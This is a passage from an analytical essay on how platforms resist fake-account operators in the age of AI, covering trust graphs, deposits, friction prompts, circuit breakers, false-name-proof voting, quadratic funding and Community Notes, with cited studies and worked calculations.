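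Max-flow can also be exploited, because it scores each account separately. If the operator trusts 1,000 fake accounts, each can receive a flow of 1 from Ann. No fake outranks the operator, but their scores add up to 1,000. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out this loophole. Max-flow therefore works better for a buyer deciding whether to trust one seller than for a platform adding up votes, unless all the votes that arrive through one link have to share its capacity.

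An operator can also overtake a rival by lowering her score. Suppose Dee has a score of 3, of which 2 reaches her through the operator, whose own score is 2. If the operator moves its trust in Dee to a new account that nobody else trusts, her score falls to 1 and the operator ranks above her. This example supports Loiseau's claim that max-flow protects scores but not ranks, contrary to Stannat and colleagues, who describe it as safe against gains in rank.

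Designers have begun to use max-flow in markets for AI agents. In *Anduin* (2026), a buyer's trust in an unfamiliar seller can't exceed the amount the buyer has already settled with sellers it knows. The limit holds however many fake accounts an operator creates, but sellers who reach it all get the same score, so the buyer can't rank them. A buyer with no history can't score anyone. A platform that wants all buyers to see the same scores has to choose which members' views to start from, which gives those members and their friends an advantage.

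### Finding fake accounts by their links

SybilGuard relies on the fact that an operator can create any number of links among its own accounts but has to deceive a person to get each link from an honest member. If ten links connect a million fake accounts to the honest network, someone who starts at an honest account and follows links at random will seldom cross one of the ten. SybilGuard traces such routes, and a member accepts a stranger only if their routes meet. Routes from the fake accounts can reach the honest network only through the same ten links, so the number of fakes accepted depends on the number of links. If each link let in 20 fakes, ten links would let in 200, whether the operator had created a thousand accounts or a million.

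This works only if the operator has few links to honest people and honest people have many links to each other. Real networks contain villages, small-language communities and hobby clubs with few outside links, and a method that treats this as a warning sign can mistake them for groups of fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites research showing that attacks at the edge of a network defeat defences of this type. AI also makes it easier for the operator to form links to honest people, because an account that chats pleasantly for months will win some real friends.

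Duniter, software for running cryptocurrencies, requires stronger links than a friend request. Its currencies pay every member a kind of basic income, so a fake member brings in extra money. In Ğ1, the first of these currencies, a newcomer needs certificates from five members, who promise to certify only people they know well. Each member can give at most 100 certificates. Every member must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the best-connected members, which prevents a long chain of fakes from growing at the edge of the network.

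Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many fakes five dishonest members could create under a simplified version of these rules. The worst case is about 20 billion, but it assumes that every well-connected member has certified all five attackers. Isenmann then tested a simple attack with 100,000 random groups of five members from the real network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. Most groups could create about 100 fakes, because five members with 100 certificates each can give 500 in total and every fake needs five. A few groups could create about 1,500.

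Isenmann calls the simple attack inefficient, so a better one might produce more fakes. The calculation also leaves out Duniter's time limits, which would slow the attack. A member can give a certificate only every five days, so five members acting alone would need about 500 days to certify 100 fakes, which would then make up less than 4% of the network. A patient operator could wait that long, but would gain little from five corrupt members. The same limits slow down honest members introducing their friends, because the rules cannot distinguish honest members from corrupt ones.

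### Vouching for programmers and researchers

Open-source software projects let anyone propose changes, and AI can now write a proposal faster than a volunteer can review it. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project restrict contributions to people a trusted member has approved. The project lists approved people, and optionally blocked ones, in a text file that other projects can choose to rely on.

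When projects share a list of approved and blocked contributors, a good contributor does not have to start again at each one. However, one careless approval can then let an operator into many projects, and an unfair block can shut a person out of them. Vouching does not establish whether a contributor uses AI, but many projects mainly want someone who will take responsibility for the code.

arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals review them, has used endorsements since 2004. Until January 2026, many newcomers qualified automatically with an email address from a university or research institute. They now also need to be an author of an earlier arXiv paper in the same field, or else find an established author there to endorse them. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor. An independent researcher may have to write to strangers, who have little basis for saying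 yes. Endorsement also limits who can submit, not how much, so it does not replace a cap on papers per author like STOC's.

### How large a deposit has to be

Let *S* be a deposit, *p* the chance that the platform catches a rule-breaker before returning it, and *g* what the rule-breaker gains. If the rule-breaker keeps the gain even when caught, the deposit deters someone who cares only about money when

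*pS* > *g*.

An operator might expect to earn $150,000 from a campaign with 10,000 accounts, or $15 per account. The NATO StratCom test described earlier gives a rough estimate of *p*, because it measured how many fake accounts each platform removed within five weeks.

| Platform | Accounts removed | Deposit needed per account |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | about $18 |
| Instagram | 22% | about $68 |
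| TikTok | 4% | $375 |

A careful operator's accounts would probably last longer than those in the test, so the deposits would have to be even larger. The operator would put up $680,000 in deposits at $68 each and lose about $150,000 of it, which would cancel the gain.

The operator can leave its accounts idle until the day they are worth most, which raises *g*. As with a refundable joining fee, waiting costs only interest, here about $34,000 a year. The operator can also ask for its deposits back straight after the campaign, so a platform has to hold each one for longer than it usually takes to discover an offence.

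Catching accounts in groups helps the platform much more than raising the deposit. If it has an independent 5% chance of catching each of 100 accounts, it will catch at least one 99.4% of the time. If that account leads to the other 99, the operator loses every deposit. Operators can prevent this by keeping their accounts' payments and devices separate, but that takes money and care. The platform also needs better evidence than a shared source of funds before it confiscates a whole group's deposits.

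A stake can instead determine how much influence a user has. On Steemit, a social network that runs on a blockchain, a vote counts for more if the voter holds more of the network's currency, and voters do not forfeit that currency for voting dishonestly. Splitting a fixed sum among 1,000 accounts gives an operator no extra weight, so the rule removes the usual reason for a Sybil attack. But Prost points out that it also lets people buy influence, and cites an analysis of four years of Steemit data that found a significant number of bots voting posts down.

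Prost proposes MagMell, a scientific publishing system in which reviewers stake some of their reputation on each assessment and lose it if later evidence contradicts them. In simulations, the system rarely showed whether a criticism of a paper was right, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Stakes therefore suit offences that a platform can establish quickly, such as sending spam, better than disputes about whether a review was fair.

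### Newcomers, cliques and lasting mistakes

Mistaken forfeitures can cost more than the abuse that deposits prevent. If a platform with a million honest users wrongly takes a $68 deposit from 1% of them each year, 10,000 people lose a total of $680,000. That is more than four times what the operator in the example hoped to earn, although the same deposits would also deter other operators. A platform that keeps the money has a reason to find users guilty, and one that pays it to accusers encourages false accusations. In MagMell, lost stakes go to nobody. A platform could give forfeited deposits to charity, and it should hold the money until users have had a chance to appeal.

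Vouching favours people who already know a member. If members lose standing when a newcomer they vouched for misbehaves, they will be careful, but they will also turn down strangers who would have behaved well. A platform can reduce this harm by offering a choice, for example between a voucher, a deposit and a few months with a low posting limit. Operators will then take whichever route is easiest, so each route has to be hard enough on its own to deter abuse.

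Groups whose members praise each other can also dominate a reputation system. Discounting praise from within a group would weaken these groups, but Prost notes that it would also discard the judgement of the people who know a subject best. Prost attributes the overwhelmingly positive feedback on eBay partly to users' fear that a bad rating would bring one in return. Secret ratings would protect honest critics but make it harder for outsiders to spot a group of fake raters.

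A public record of who vouched for whom reveals people's friendships, which could endanger members of a persecuted group. Records can also outlast the reasons for keeping them. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer withdraw a rating, but the registry only marks it as withdrawn and never deletes it. A platform can let old offences count for less each year, which gives people a second chance but also benefits operators who are willing to wait.

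Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, from an issuer that cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. Newcomers would no longer need to pay dues, because a cheat could not return as a newcomer. Someone banned by mistake could not return either, so the system would need appeals and bans that expire.

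## Friction applied to everyone

Friction is a delay, prompt or extra step that every user meets before an action takes effect, unlike probation and deposits, which mainly affect newcomers. A platform might ask "Are you sure?" before each reply, or wait ten minutes before publishing it. Friction applies to the first post of the day as much as the fiftieth, whereas a rate limit affects only accounts that reach a threshold, so most people never notice it. Unlike a fee, which transfers or burns money, friction uses up time and attention that nobody else receives.

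*The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) compares friction to speed humps, which one study linked to much lower odds of injury or death among children struck by cars. Unlike a speed hump, which slows every car regardless of who is driving, a prompt slows only someone who has to stop and read it. This is a serious weakness on a platform full of AI-run accounts.

### People give up and software does not

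If ten million people each spend five seconds a day on a prompt, together they lose about 13,900 hours a day. A program can dismiss the same prompt almost instantly. Delays are no harder for it, because 10,000 accounts can wait out the same ten minutes at once, and the operator can start ten minutes earlier. A quiz costs the operator a little more, but a language model can answer one for about a tenth of a cent, roughly what it costs to write a post.

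Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, a tenth of them automated, and adds a step that makes people abandon 10% of their posts. Automated accounts lose only 1% of theirs, perhaps because a few badly written programs can't complete the step.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by people | 900,000 | 810,000 |
| Automated posts | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Automated share | 10% | 10.9% |

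The platform has lost 90 human posts for each automated post it stopped, and the automated share of posts has gone up. If half the posts had been automated at the start, that share would have risen from 50% to 52.4%. The operator can replace the 1,000 automated posts that were stopped by making about 1,010 more attempts.

Like a fee, friction improves the mix only when unwanted posters give up more readily than everyone else.

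### Wikis that began to require accounts

The best field evidence on who gives up comes from wikis, websites that their visitors write and edit. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom, that suddenly began requiring an account to edit. They compared activity in the eight weeks before and after each change, allowing for trends already under way on each wiki. They counted an edit as damage if another user later undid it completely.

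| Typical wiki, per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits later undone | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The mix of edits did improve here. The share that were undone fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, because vandals gave up more readily than other people. But the typical wiki lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided. The amount of text that survived later edits, a second measure of quality, fell by 44%.

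People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the new rule only required them to log in. The number of their edits that were kept fell by more than a third. Hill and Shaw think this happened because edits by unregistered visitors prompt regular members to make improvements of their own. If so, a community that turns away casual visitors also loses some of its regular members' contributions.

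The wikis' administrators generally asked for the change, and Hill and Shaw had no comparable group of wikis that kept open editing, so something else happening at the same time could explain part of the effect. The results also varied widely, with kept edits rising on 50 of the wikis and falling on 86.

These wikis made the change in 2012 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about AI. A casual vandal gains almost nothing from defacing a page about a television series and may not bother to register first. An operator paid to place links would use a program to register. The 77% fall in damage is therefore a poor guide to how well requiring registration would work against a well-funded operator, but the loss of good edits would probably recur.

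The English-language Wikipedia has never required an account for ordinary editing, but it has made starting an article harder. Volunteers wanted to stop new accounts from publishing articles directly, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, rejected a trial in 2011. It supported one in 2017 and supplied researchers to study it. During the trial, only accounts with "confirmed" status, which takes a few days and a few edits to get, could create articles in the main encyclopedia. When the trial ended in 2018, 88.8% of participants in the community's discussion backed making the rule permanent, according to The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper.

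That vote shows the rule was popular with people who already edited Wikipedia and had to clean up bad new articles. People who gave up on a first article were unlikely to vote. The rule would also do little to stop a patient operator, whose accounts can all wait at the same time and for whom ten AI-written edits would cost about a cent.

### Slowing the people who pass posts on

A defender of friction can reply that adding it to the share button would slow the ordinary users who spread AI-written posts, even if it didn't stop machines from posting. An AI-written post that nobody shares reaches few readers, and most Americans who saw Russian propaganda on Twitter in 2016 saw it because ordinary users had retweeted it.

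A small drop in how often people reshare can cause a larger drop in a post's total views. If each view leads, through resharing, to an average of *R* further views, and *R* is less than 1, then each initial view produces 1/(1 − *R*) views in total, counting itself. When *R* is 0.8, the total is 5. If friction makes people reshare 10% less, *R* falls to 0.72 and the total falls to about 3.6, which is 29% lower.

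An operator can weaken this effect by having its own accounts do some of the resharing. If those accounts do a fifth of the resharing and ignore the prompt, *R* falls only to 0.736, and total views fall by 24% instead of 29%, which is still a useful reduction. The greater problem is that the prompt also reduces the spread of honest posts. If people reshare everything 10% less, true and false reports both lose 29% of their views, so readers see less of both, in the same proportions as before.

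In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found a similar multiplying effect in a simulation fitted to 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. Prompts that made people share such stories 5% less reduced total posts about them by 15%. A 10% reduction in sharing cut total posts by 26%, and a 20% reduction cut them by 40%. The simulation applies the prompt's effect to every account that discusses a story, so it makes no allowance for automated accounts that ignore the prompt.

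Twitter tried something similar during the same election. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the vote, it changed the retweet button to prompt users to add a comment, though they could still retweet without one. According to Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020), retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets, which carry a comment, rose by 26%, and the combined total fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets replaced at most about one in ten of the lost retweets.

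Most of the comments added little. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained only one word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter had hoped for more thoughtful sharing, and it restored the ordinary retweet button on 16 December.

In *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024), Ershov and Morales used more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets to study how the change affected news. Sharing and visits to the outlets' websites both fell significantly. In Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds* (2023), Morales puts the average fall in retweets at over 15%. The fall was more than 20% for liberal outlets but only 5% for conservative ones, because conservative users changed their behaviour less. Outlets where misinformation was more common did not lose a larger share of their retweets than other outlets, and may have lost a slightly smaller one.

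Twitter reduced the sharing of news without making the shared news more reliable. Although the rule was the same for everyone, it unintentionally favored outlets whose readers ignored the prompt. The exact figures call for some caution because they compare sharing before and after the change in the weeks around a presidential election, which is an unusual time.

### Prompts that ask people to think again

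If slowing everyone equally leaves the mix unchanged, a prompt has to make people more selective. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports the largest experiment on this, which dealt with offensive replies on Twitter. When someone was about to send a reply that software had judged offensive, a box showed it to them again and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The experiment ran for six weeks in early 2021 and covered 219,052 users who had written at least one such reply. Twitter randomly chose half of them not to see the box.

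People who got the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.8 each compared with 6.2 without it. Their total number of replies did not change significantly. Of the replies that triggered the prompt, people sent 69% as written, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and their prompted tweets drew fewer offensive replies.

This is good evidence that the prompts bring a small benefit with almost no loss of conversation. Only people whose draft looked offensive saw a prompt, so this is not quite friction for everyone. That targeting probably explains why the total number of replies stayed about the same. It depends on a classifier that judges words, which works the same way whoever wrote them. When Twitter had people check a sample of the replies that qualified for a prompt, they judged 95% to be toxic. The method reduces privacy,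 because the platform has to analyse replies that may never be published. It also relies on the writer having second thoughts, and an AI system told to harass someone would send the reply anyway.

Twitter also asked people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* quotes the company's results from September 2020. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Twitter did not give the starting level in that announcement. If 10 people in 100 had been opening the article first, a 33% rise would bring that to about 13. Some people decided not to retweet after reading, but the figures don't show how many, or whether the articles they dropped were worse than the ones they shared.

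Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used more demanding friction against racial profiling in 2016. People reporting a "suspicious person" had to answer questions about what the person was doing, and they could not continue if they described the person only by race. Garland and colleagues report that profiling fell by 75%, by the company's own account, while people abandoned 50% more reports. Some of the abandoned reports were presumably racial profiling, but others may have described real burglaries. The form would barely slow an AI-run account, because a language model could fill it in within a second.

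Accuracy prompts target false news more directly. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and others in which people who rated the accuracy of one headline before scrolling through an imitation news feed then shared better content than a control group. In other experiments, people who had to explain why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false ones.

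Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that accuracy prompts bring a 10–20% improvement, and doubt that effects far beyond 20% are likely without a breakthrough in teaching people to judge information. If that meant sharing 10–20% fewer false stories, someone who would have shared ten would still share eight or nine. Even this gain is uncertain. Garland and colleagues describe research on accuracy prompts and warning labels as mixed, both on whether they work and on whether people stop noticing them. Pennycook's participants also said what they would share, which is easier to change than what people do on their own accounts among friends.

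Jahn and colleagues used a simulation to work out when friction might improve quality across a whole network. They published the final version in the journal *npj Complexity* as *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025). The earlier version sets out the steps:

1. An active user posts something new half the time and otherwise tries to reshare a post from their feed.
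2. With probability *f*, friction stops the reshare.
3. If it doesn't, the user picks a post to reshare, favouring the most engaging ones.
4. A user who has met friction before may have learned from it, with probability *ℓ*, and then favours the posts of highest quality instead.

Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. This matches what happened to news on Twitter. When *f* was 10% and everyone learned, average quality rose by more than a third. When people learned half the time, the gain was about half as large. Raising *f* above 10% did not improve quality further, because it stopped people who had learned to choose good posts from sharing them.

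This result depends entirely on the learning, which the simulation assumes will happen. Jahn and colleagues suggest producing it with short quizzes on a platform's rules. A Norwegian public broadcaster has done something similar in its comment section, where it asked readers questions about the article. The simulation does not distinguish people from automated accounts, so it can't show what would happen if some accounts passed every quiz and went on sharing junk. In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen (2025) said the researchers' next step was a test in real conditions.

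Prompts also become less effective with repetition. In the Twitter experiment, people were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the box, and with each further prompt they became more likely to send it unchanged. Katsaros and colleagues allowed at most two prompts per person per day. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling, also describes the opposite risk, that too much friction can annoy people into abandoning the intervention. A prompt should stay effective for longer if it appears rarely, which, like the simulation results, supports a low *f*.

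### Holding back posts that spread fast

A platform can also attach friction to a post instead of to the person sharing it, as WhatsApp does when it restricts messages that people have already forwarded many times. A program can click through prompts meant to slow people down, but it can't bypass this kind of friction, because the platform itself stops recommending or delivering the post.

If American share prices fall by a set amount, stock exchanges halt all trading, by people and programs alike, for several minutes or until the next day. A similar "circuit breaker" on a social network would slow any post or topic that was spreading unusually fast, for example by leaving it out of recommendations until someone had checked it.

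Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated circuit breakers with the same data. Making false stories 10% less contagious four hours after they took off cut total posts about them by 45%. Removing every post about them after four hours cut the total by 56%, and removing them after half an hour cut it by 94%. The mild slowdown had most of the effect of removal at four hours, and it is much easier to reverse after a mistake.

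All these figures assume that the platform acts on every false story. If it acted on only one in five, and those were typical, the 45% reduction would shrink to about 9%. A neutral circuit breaker would slow everything that spreads fast, so the platform wouldn't need to identify false stories, but true stories would be slowed too.

Field evidence is scarce and not very encouraging. Twitter recommended tweets from accounts that people did not follow if someone they knew had liked the tweet or followed its author. It stopped doing this during the 2020 election and found no statistically significant change in the prevalence of misinformation. It then restored the recommendations because people were discovering fewer new conversations. The test was weaker than it may seem, because prevalence is a proportion. A measure that slows good and bad posts equally would leave prevalence unchanged even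 if fewer people saw the bad ones.

Friction on a single post is also easy to get around if copies can circulate. Twitter disabled the retweet button on one of Donald Trump's tweets under its policy on election misinformation. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action* counted 24,721 retweets of the original, but 72,779 retweets of other people's quote tweets of it, which the disabled button did not affect. A circuit breaker would have to recognise the same story in quotations, screenshots and the AI-rewritten copies that also get around WhatsApp's forwarding limits.

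An operator could use a circuit breaker to suppress other people's posts. If a thousand of the operator's accounts suddenly share a journalist's report on a corrupt mayor, the report's spread looks abnormal and the platform holds it back. At ten cents each, the accounts would cost $100. If the platform counted only shares from long-standing accounts when measuring speed, the attack would cost more but would still be possible.

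### Cooling-off periods and queues

A cooling-off period delays every post by a fixed time, whether or not it is popular. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) includes such delays among the kinds of friction a government might require. Its title compares this regulation to American rules on when, where and how people may speak, such as limits on loudspeakers at night, which apply regardless of the speaker's opinion.

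A delay gives an angry person time to withdraw a post, and the reply prompt suggests that a minority would. It gives someone running automated accounts no reason to do so, so its main use against automation is to let moderators or detection software check posts before anyone else sees them. If nobody checks posts during the delay, it only makes the site slower.

A pre-publication queue makes the check compulsory, because nothing appears until a reviewer approves it. English-language Wikipedia has long steered newcomers towards one, where volunteers review draft articles. infoDOCKET's *Research Report Looks at Wikipedia Article Creation Trends* (2014) summarises Wikimedia Foundation research which found that Wikipedia kept nearly all the articles that had started as drafts. That survival rate doesn't count good articles that never got through the queue, and sending newcomers there appeared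 to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles they produced, presumably because of the large backlog.

AI makes the backlog a much bigger problem. Suppose honest newcomers submit 800 drafts a day and volunteers can review 900, so the queue stays short. If an operator then adds 1,000 AI-written drafts a day, the backlog grows by 900 a day, and after a month a new draft has to wait another 30 days. Assuming each draft costs one cent, the operator spends $300 over the month. The drafts cause this delay even if none of them passes review. A queue therefore needs some limit on submissions, and the limit works only to the extent that something stops the operator from opening more accounts.

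### Urgent news

Delays do the most harm when people need information quickly. If a dam is failing and the people below it have 15 minutes to leave, a 10-minute hold on a witness's post uses up most of that time. A false report would spread in much the same way, and a neutral rule has no means of separating the two. Somebody has to check, and reviewers who speak the local language may be asleep.

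Ershov and Morales found that visits to news sites fell after the retweet change, which shows that even mild friction can reduce access to ordinary news. This does not establish how many people would miss a warning, because that depends on what other channels they have. Exempting fire services and weather agencies would help, but the first reports of a disaster often come from people nearby who are not on any platform's list of exempt accounts. Exemptions would also make hijacked official accounts more valuable to an operator.

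A platform can limit the harm by delaying only recommendations to strangers. The witness's followers and neighbours then still see the post at once and can share it themselves. False alarms also reach these people immediately, so the platform gives up some protection. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for posts about immediate physical danger, but a platform can usually wait an hour before showing a rumour about a politician to a wider audience.

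## Counting rules that give extra accounts little weight

A platform can let people open as many accounts as they like and try to give the extra ones little weight when it adds up votes, ratings or donations. Delays and prompts don't reduce the influence of each account an operator runs.

### Rules that give nobody a reason to vote twice

In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from taking part under more than one name. One vote per account fails this test. If one person prefers A and two prefer B, A's supporter can open two more accounts and win by three votes to two.

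One false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options is that an option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise the platform tosses a coin. Someone who wants B when everyone else has chosen A can force the toss with one vote, and a second vote adds nothing. Unfortunately, 100 votes for A and one for B also lead to a coin toss. Conitzer showed in 2008 that, in a sense, no false-name-proof rule comes closer to majority voting. With three or more options, the best such rule picks two at random, ignoring the votes, and then applies the two-option rule to them.

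Better rules become possible if extra accounts cost money. Suppose a tie gives each option a 50% chance of winning, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leader's chance, so that a lead of 50 makes victory certain. Someone to whom winning is worth $20 gains at most 20 cents from another vote, which is less than the 26 cents that a US phone verification costs. An operator to whom winning is worth $10,000 gains up to $100. A rule that deterred that operator could add only 0.0026 points per vote, and an option would need a lead of about 19,000 votes to be certain of winning. On a forum that voted 200 to 100, the more popular option would win 50.26% of the time, so the rule works well only when the electorate is huge or the stakes are small.

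A platform can also keep majority voting and check the identities of only some voters. If A beats B by 600 votes to 400, Conitzer and Yokoo propose checking 401 of A's voters. An operator behind several of those accounts can pass the check for only one. The platform removes the accounts that fail and repeats the process with the remaining votes. The first round leaves 599 accounts unchecked, but genuine voters without documents lose their votes if the platform picks them.

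### Why splitting an account pays

Many designers have tried to limit the influence of large participants by making voting weight grow more slowly than money or activity. A forum might set an account's voting weight to the square root of its number of posts. An account with 10,000 posts has a weight of 100, only ten times that of an account with 100 posts. But an operator who spreads the 10,000 posts over 100 accounts gets a weight of 10 from each, or 1,000 in total.

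The same thing happens under any rule of this kind. Let *f*(*w*) be the weight of an account with an amount *w* of money or activity. If weight grows less than proportionally, then the weight per unit, *f*(*w*)/*w*, falls as *w* rises. Splitting *w* equally over *n* accounts leaves each with the smaller amount *w*/*n*, which earns more weight per unit. The total number of units has not changed, so

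*n* × *f*(*w*/*n*) > *f*(*w*).

If weight grows more than proportionally with the money in an account, people gain by pooling their money in one account. Only a proportional rule makes the number of accounts irrelevant, and it gives someone with 1,000 times as much money 1,000 times as much influence, as on Steemit.

A charge for each account reduces the gain from splitting a budget across accounts but doesn't remove it. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues prove in *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) that an operator's influence still grows in proportion to its budget once the budget is large. Under the square-root rule, an operator with a budget *A*, facing a cost *c* for each account, does best by spending a further *c* on votes in each one, which produces *A*/(2√*c*) votes in total. The figures below are for a budget of $10,000, which would produce about 100 votes in a single account.

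| Cost per account | Accounts | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| $4 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| $100 | 50 | 500 |

Even a $100 charge, which would drive away most honest users, would leave the operator with five times as many votes as a rich person who uses only one account.

Bennett and colleagues applied the result to 50 past votes at five organisations whose members vote with cryptocurrency tokens. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need an average of $303 million in tokens to match everyone else's votes under proportional voting. Under a square-root rule, the attacker would need about $75,000 if they split it across accounts, but the same sum in one account would yield only 0.4% of the votes needed. The calculation assumes that honest holders neither split their own tokens nor turn out in greater numbers to resist. If they all split their tokens too, the outcome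 is the same as under proportional voting, minus the fees.

Splitting also makes it hard to check whether a few people hold most of the influence. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 for two people with $10 each. If one of them splits the money into accounts of $9 and $1, it rises to 0.3, although neither person is richer or poorer. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves that any measure unaffected by splitting can depend only on total wealth, so it cannot show how that wealth is divided among people.

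### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding shows how expensive the splitting problem can be. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* for projects, such as free software, that benefit many people but give each person little reason to contribute alone. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a sponsor pays the difference between that amount and the total donated.

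- One account that gives $100 earns the project (√100)² = $100, so the sponsor adds nothing.
- If 100 accounts give $1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, and the sponsor adds $9,900.

If 100 people really made those donations, they show that the project matters to many people, and the design is meant to subsidize such projects. But a single operator who made them all to its own project would collect $10,000 after spending $100 on donations and perhaps $26 on phone verifications.

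A sponsor can reduce the subsidy by giving the quadratic formula a weight of only one tenth and the ordinary sum of donations a weight of nine tenths. An operator who gives $1 from each of 20 accounts then gets $40 from the quadratic part and $18 from the ordinary part, a total of $58 for a $20 outlay. Buterin and colleagues say identity verification is clearly necessary, because otherwise the first fraudster could drain the fund.

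That danger exists even when the sums are small. Gitcoin, which runs quadratic funding rounds, describes a July 2023 pilot on the social network Lens in which donations replaced "likes". Fake accounts appeared almost immediately, even though the sponsor's pool held only $10,000.

Limiting each person to one account stops splitting but not cooperation between real people. Suppose two voters each have 100 points to divide between projects, and a project's votes are the sum of the square roots of the points it gets from each voter. If each voter gives all their points to a different project, both projects get 10 votes. If the voters agree to give 50 points each to both projects, both get 14.1. The 2025 study *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* describes this attack on a programme with a fixed list of voters, where it finds that splitting is not a concern.

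Large conspiracies among people are harder to sustain. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each donate $1,000 under the reduced subsidy and share the proceeds equally, for $10,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, so everyone is tempted to cheat. An operator who controls all 100 accounts has no such temptation, so 100 fake donors are more dependable than 100 human conspirators.

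### How Community Notes counts agreement

A platform can also give little weight to agreement among accounts that always agree. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024), ranking by engagement can let small groups of very active, extreme users crowd out everyone else. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes content that wins approval from people who usually disagree.

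The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then tries to explain every rating with a formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
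- *i*ᵤ is the rater's own leniency.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software infers these viewpoints by finding the values that best fit the whole record of ratings. Under the basic rule, X shows a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

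The two invented notes below show the difference this makes. The mean is 0.17, and the raters are of average leniency.

| | Partisan jibe | Sourced correction |
|---|---|---|
| Note's helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −0.8 | −0.37 | 0.59 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at +0.8 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

If another 1,000 accounts with a viewpoint of +0.8 rate the jibe helpful, an ordinary count gives it 1,000 more votes. This formula already predicts their approval from their viewpoint, so the note's helpfulness score can stay almost the same. To raise the score much, an operator needs approval from both sides, and an account's side depends on how it has rated many other notes.

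An operator can still build accounts on both sides by giving each one a consistent record and waiting. AI makes this easy, since a language model can read a note and rate it as a supporter of either side would. Blocking a note is probably easier than getting one shown, because opposition from accounts on one side may be enough to make the note look partisan.

### What Community Notes achieves and how it fails

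Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, review studies of its effects, some of which find that people engage with and spread misleading posts less once a note appears. The evidence is weaker for posts early in their spread and for posts by influential users. Requiring agreement also keeps most notes from being published. Up to January 2025, X had published only 8.3% of the notes volunteers submitted, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most posts are past their peak. In one study, 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

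Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm itself by running X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes deserved to appear. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm wrongly held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it held back 30–40% of them even under favourable conditions, and over 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. The notes it published under favourable conditions were nearly as helpful as the ones it should have published.

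The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When these raters made up about 12% of the total and always did this, the algorithm published no helpful notes. It has a filter that ignores raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time, but by this point the saboteurs had changed the outcomes enough to pass it.

Saboteurs who targeted only one side's notes needed larger numbers. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every helpful note from that side and left the other side's notes almost untouched. This attack is easier to detect than indiscriminate sabotage, because the share of the targeted side's notes that got published fell from about 20% to 1%. If honest raters were polarised or rated mostly their own side's notes, saboteurs making up as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

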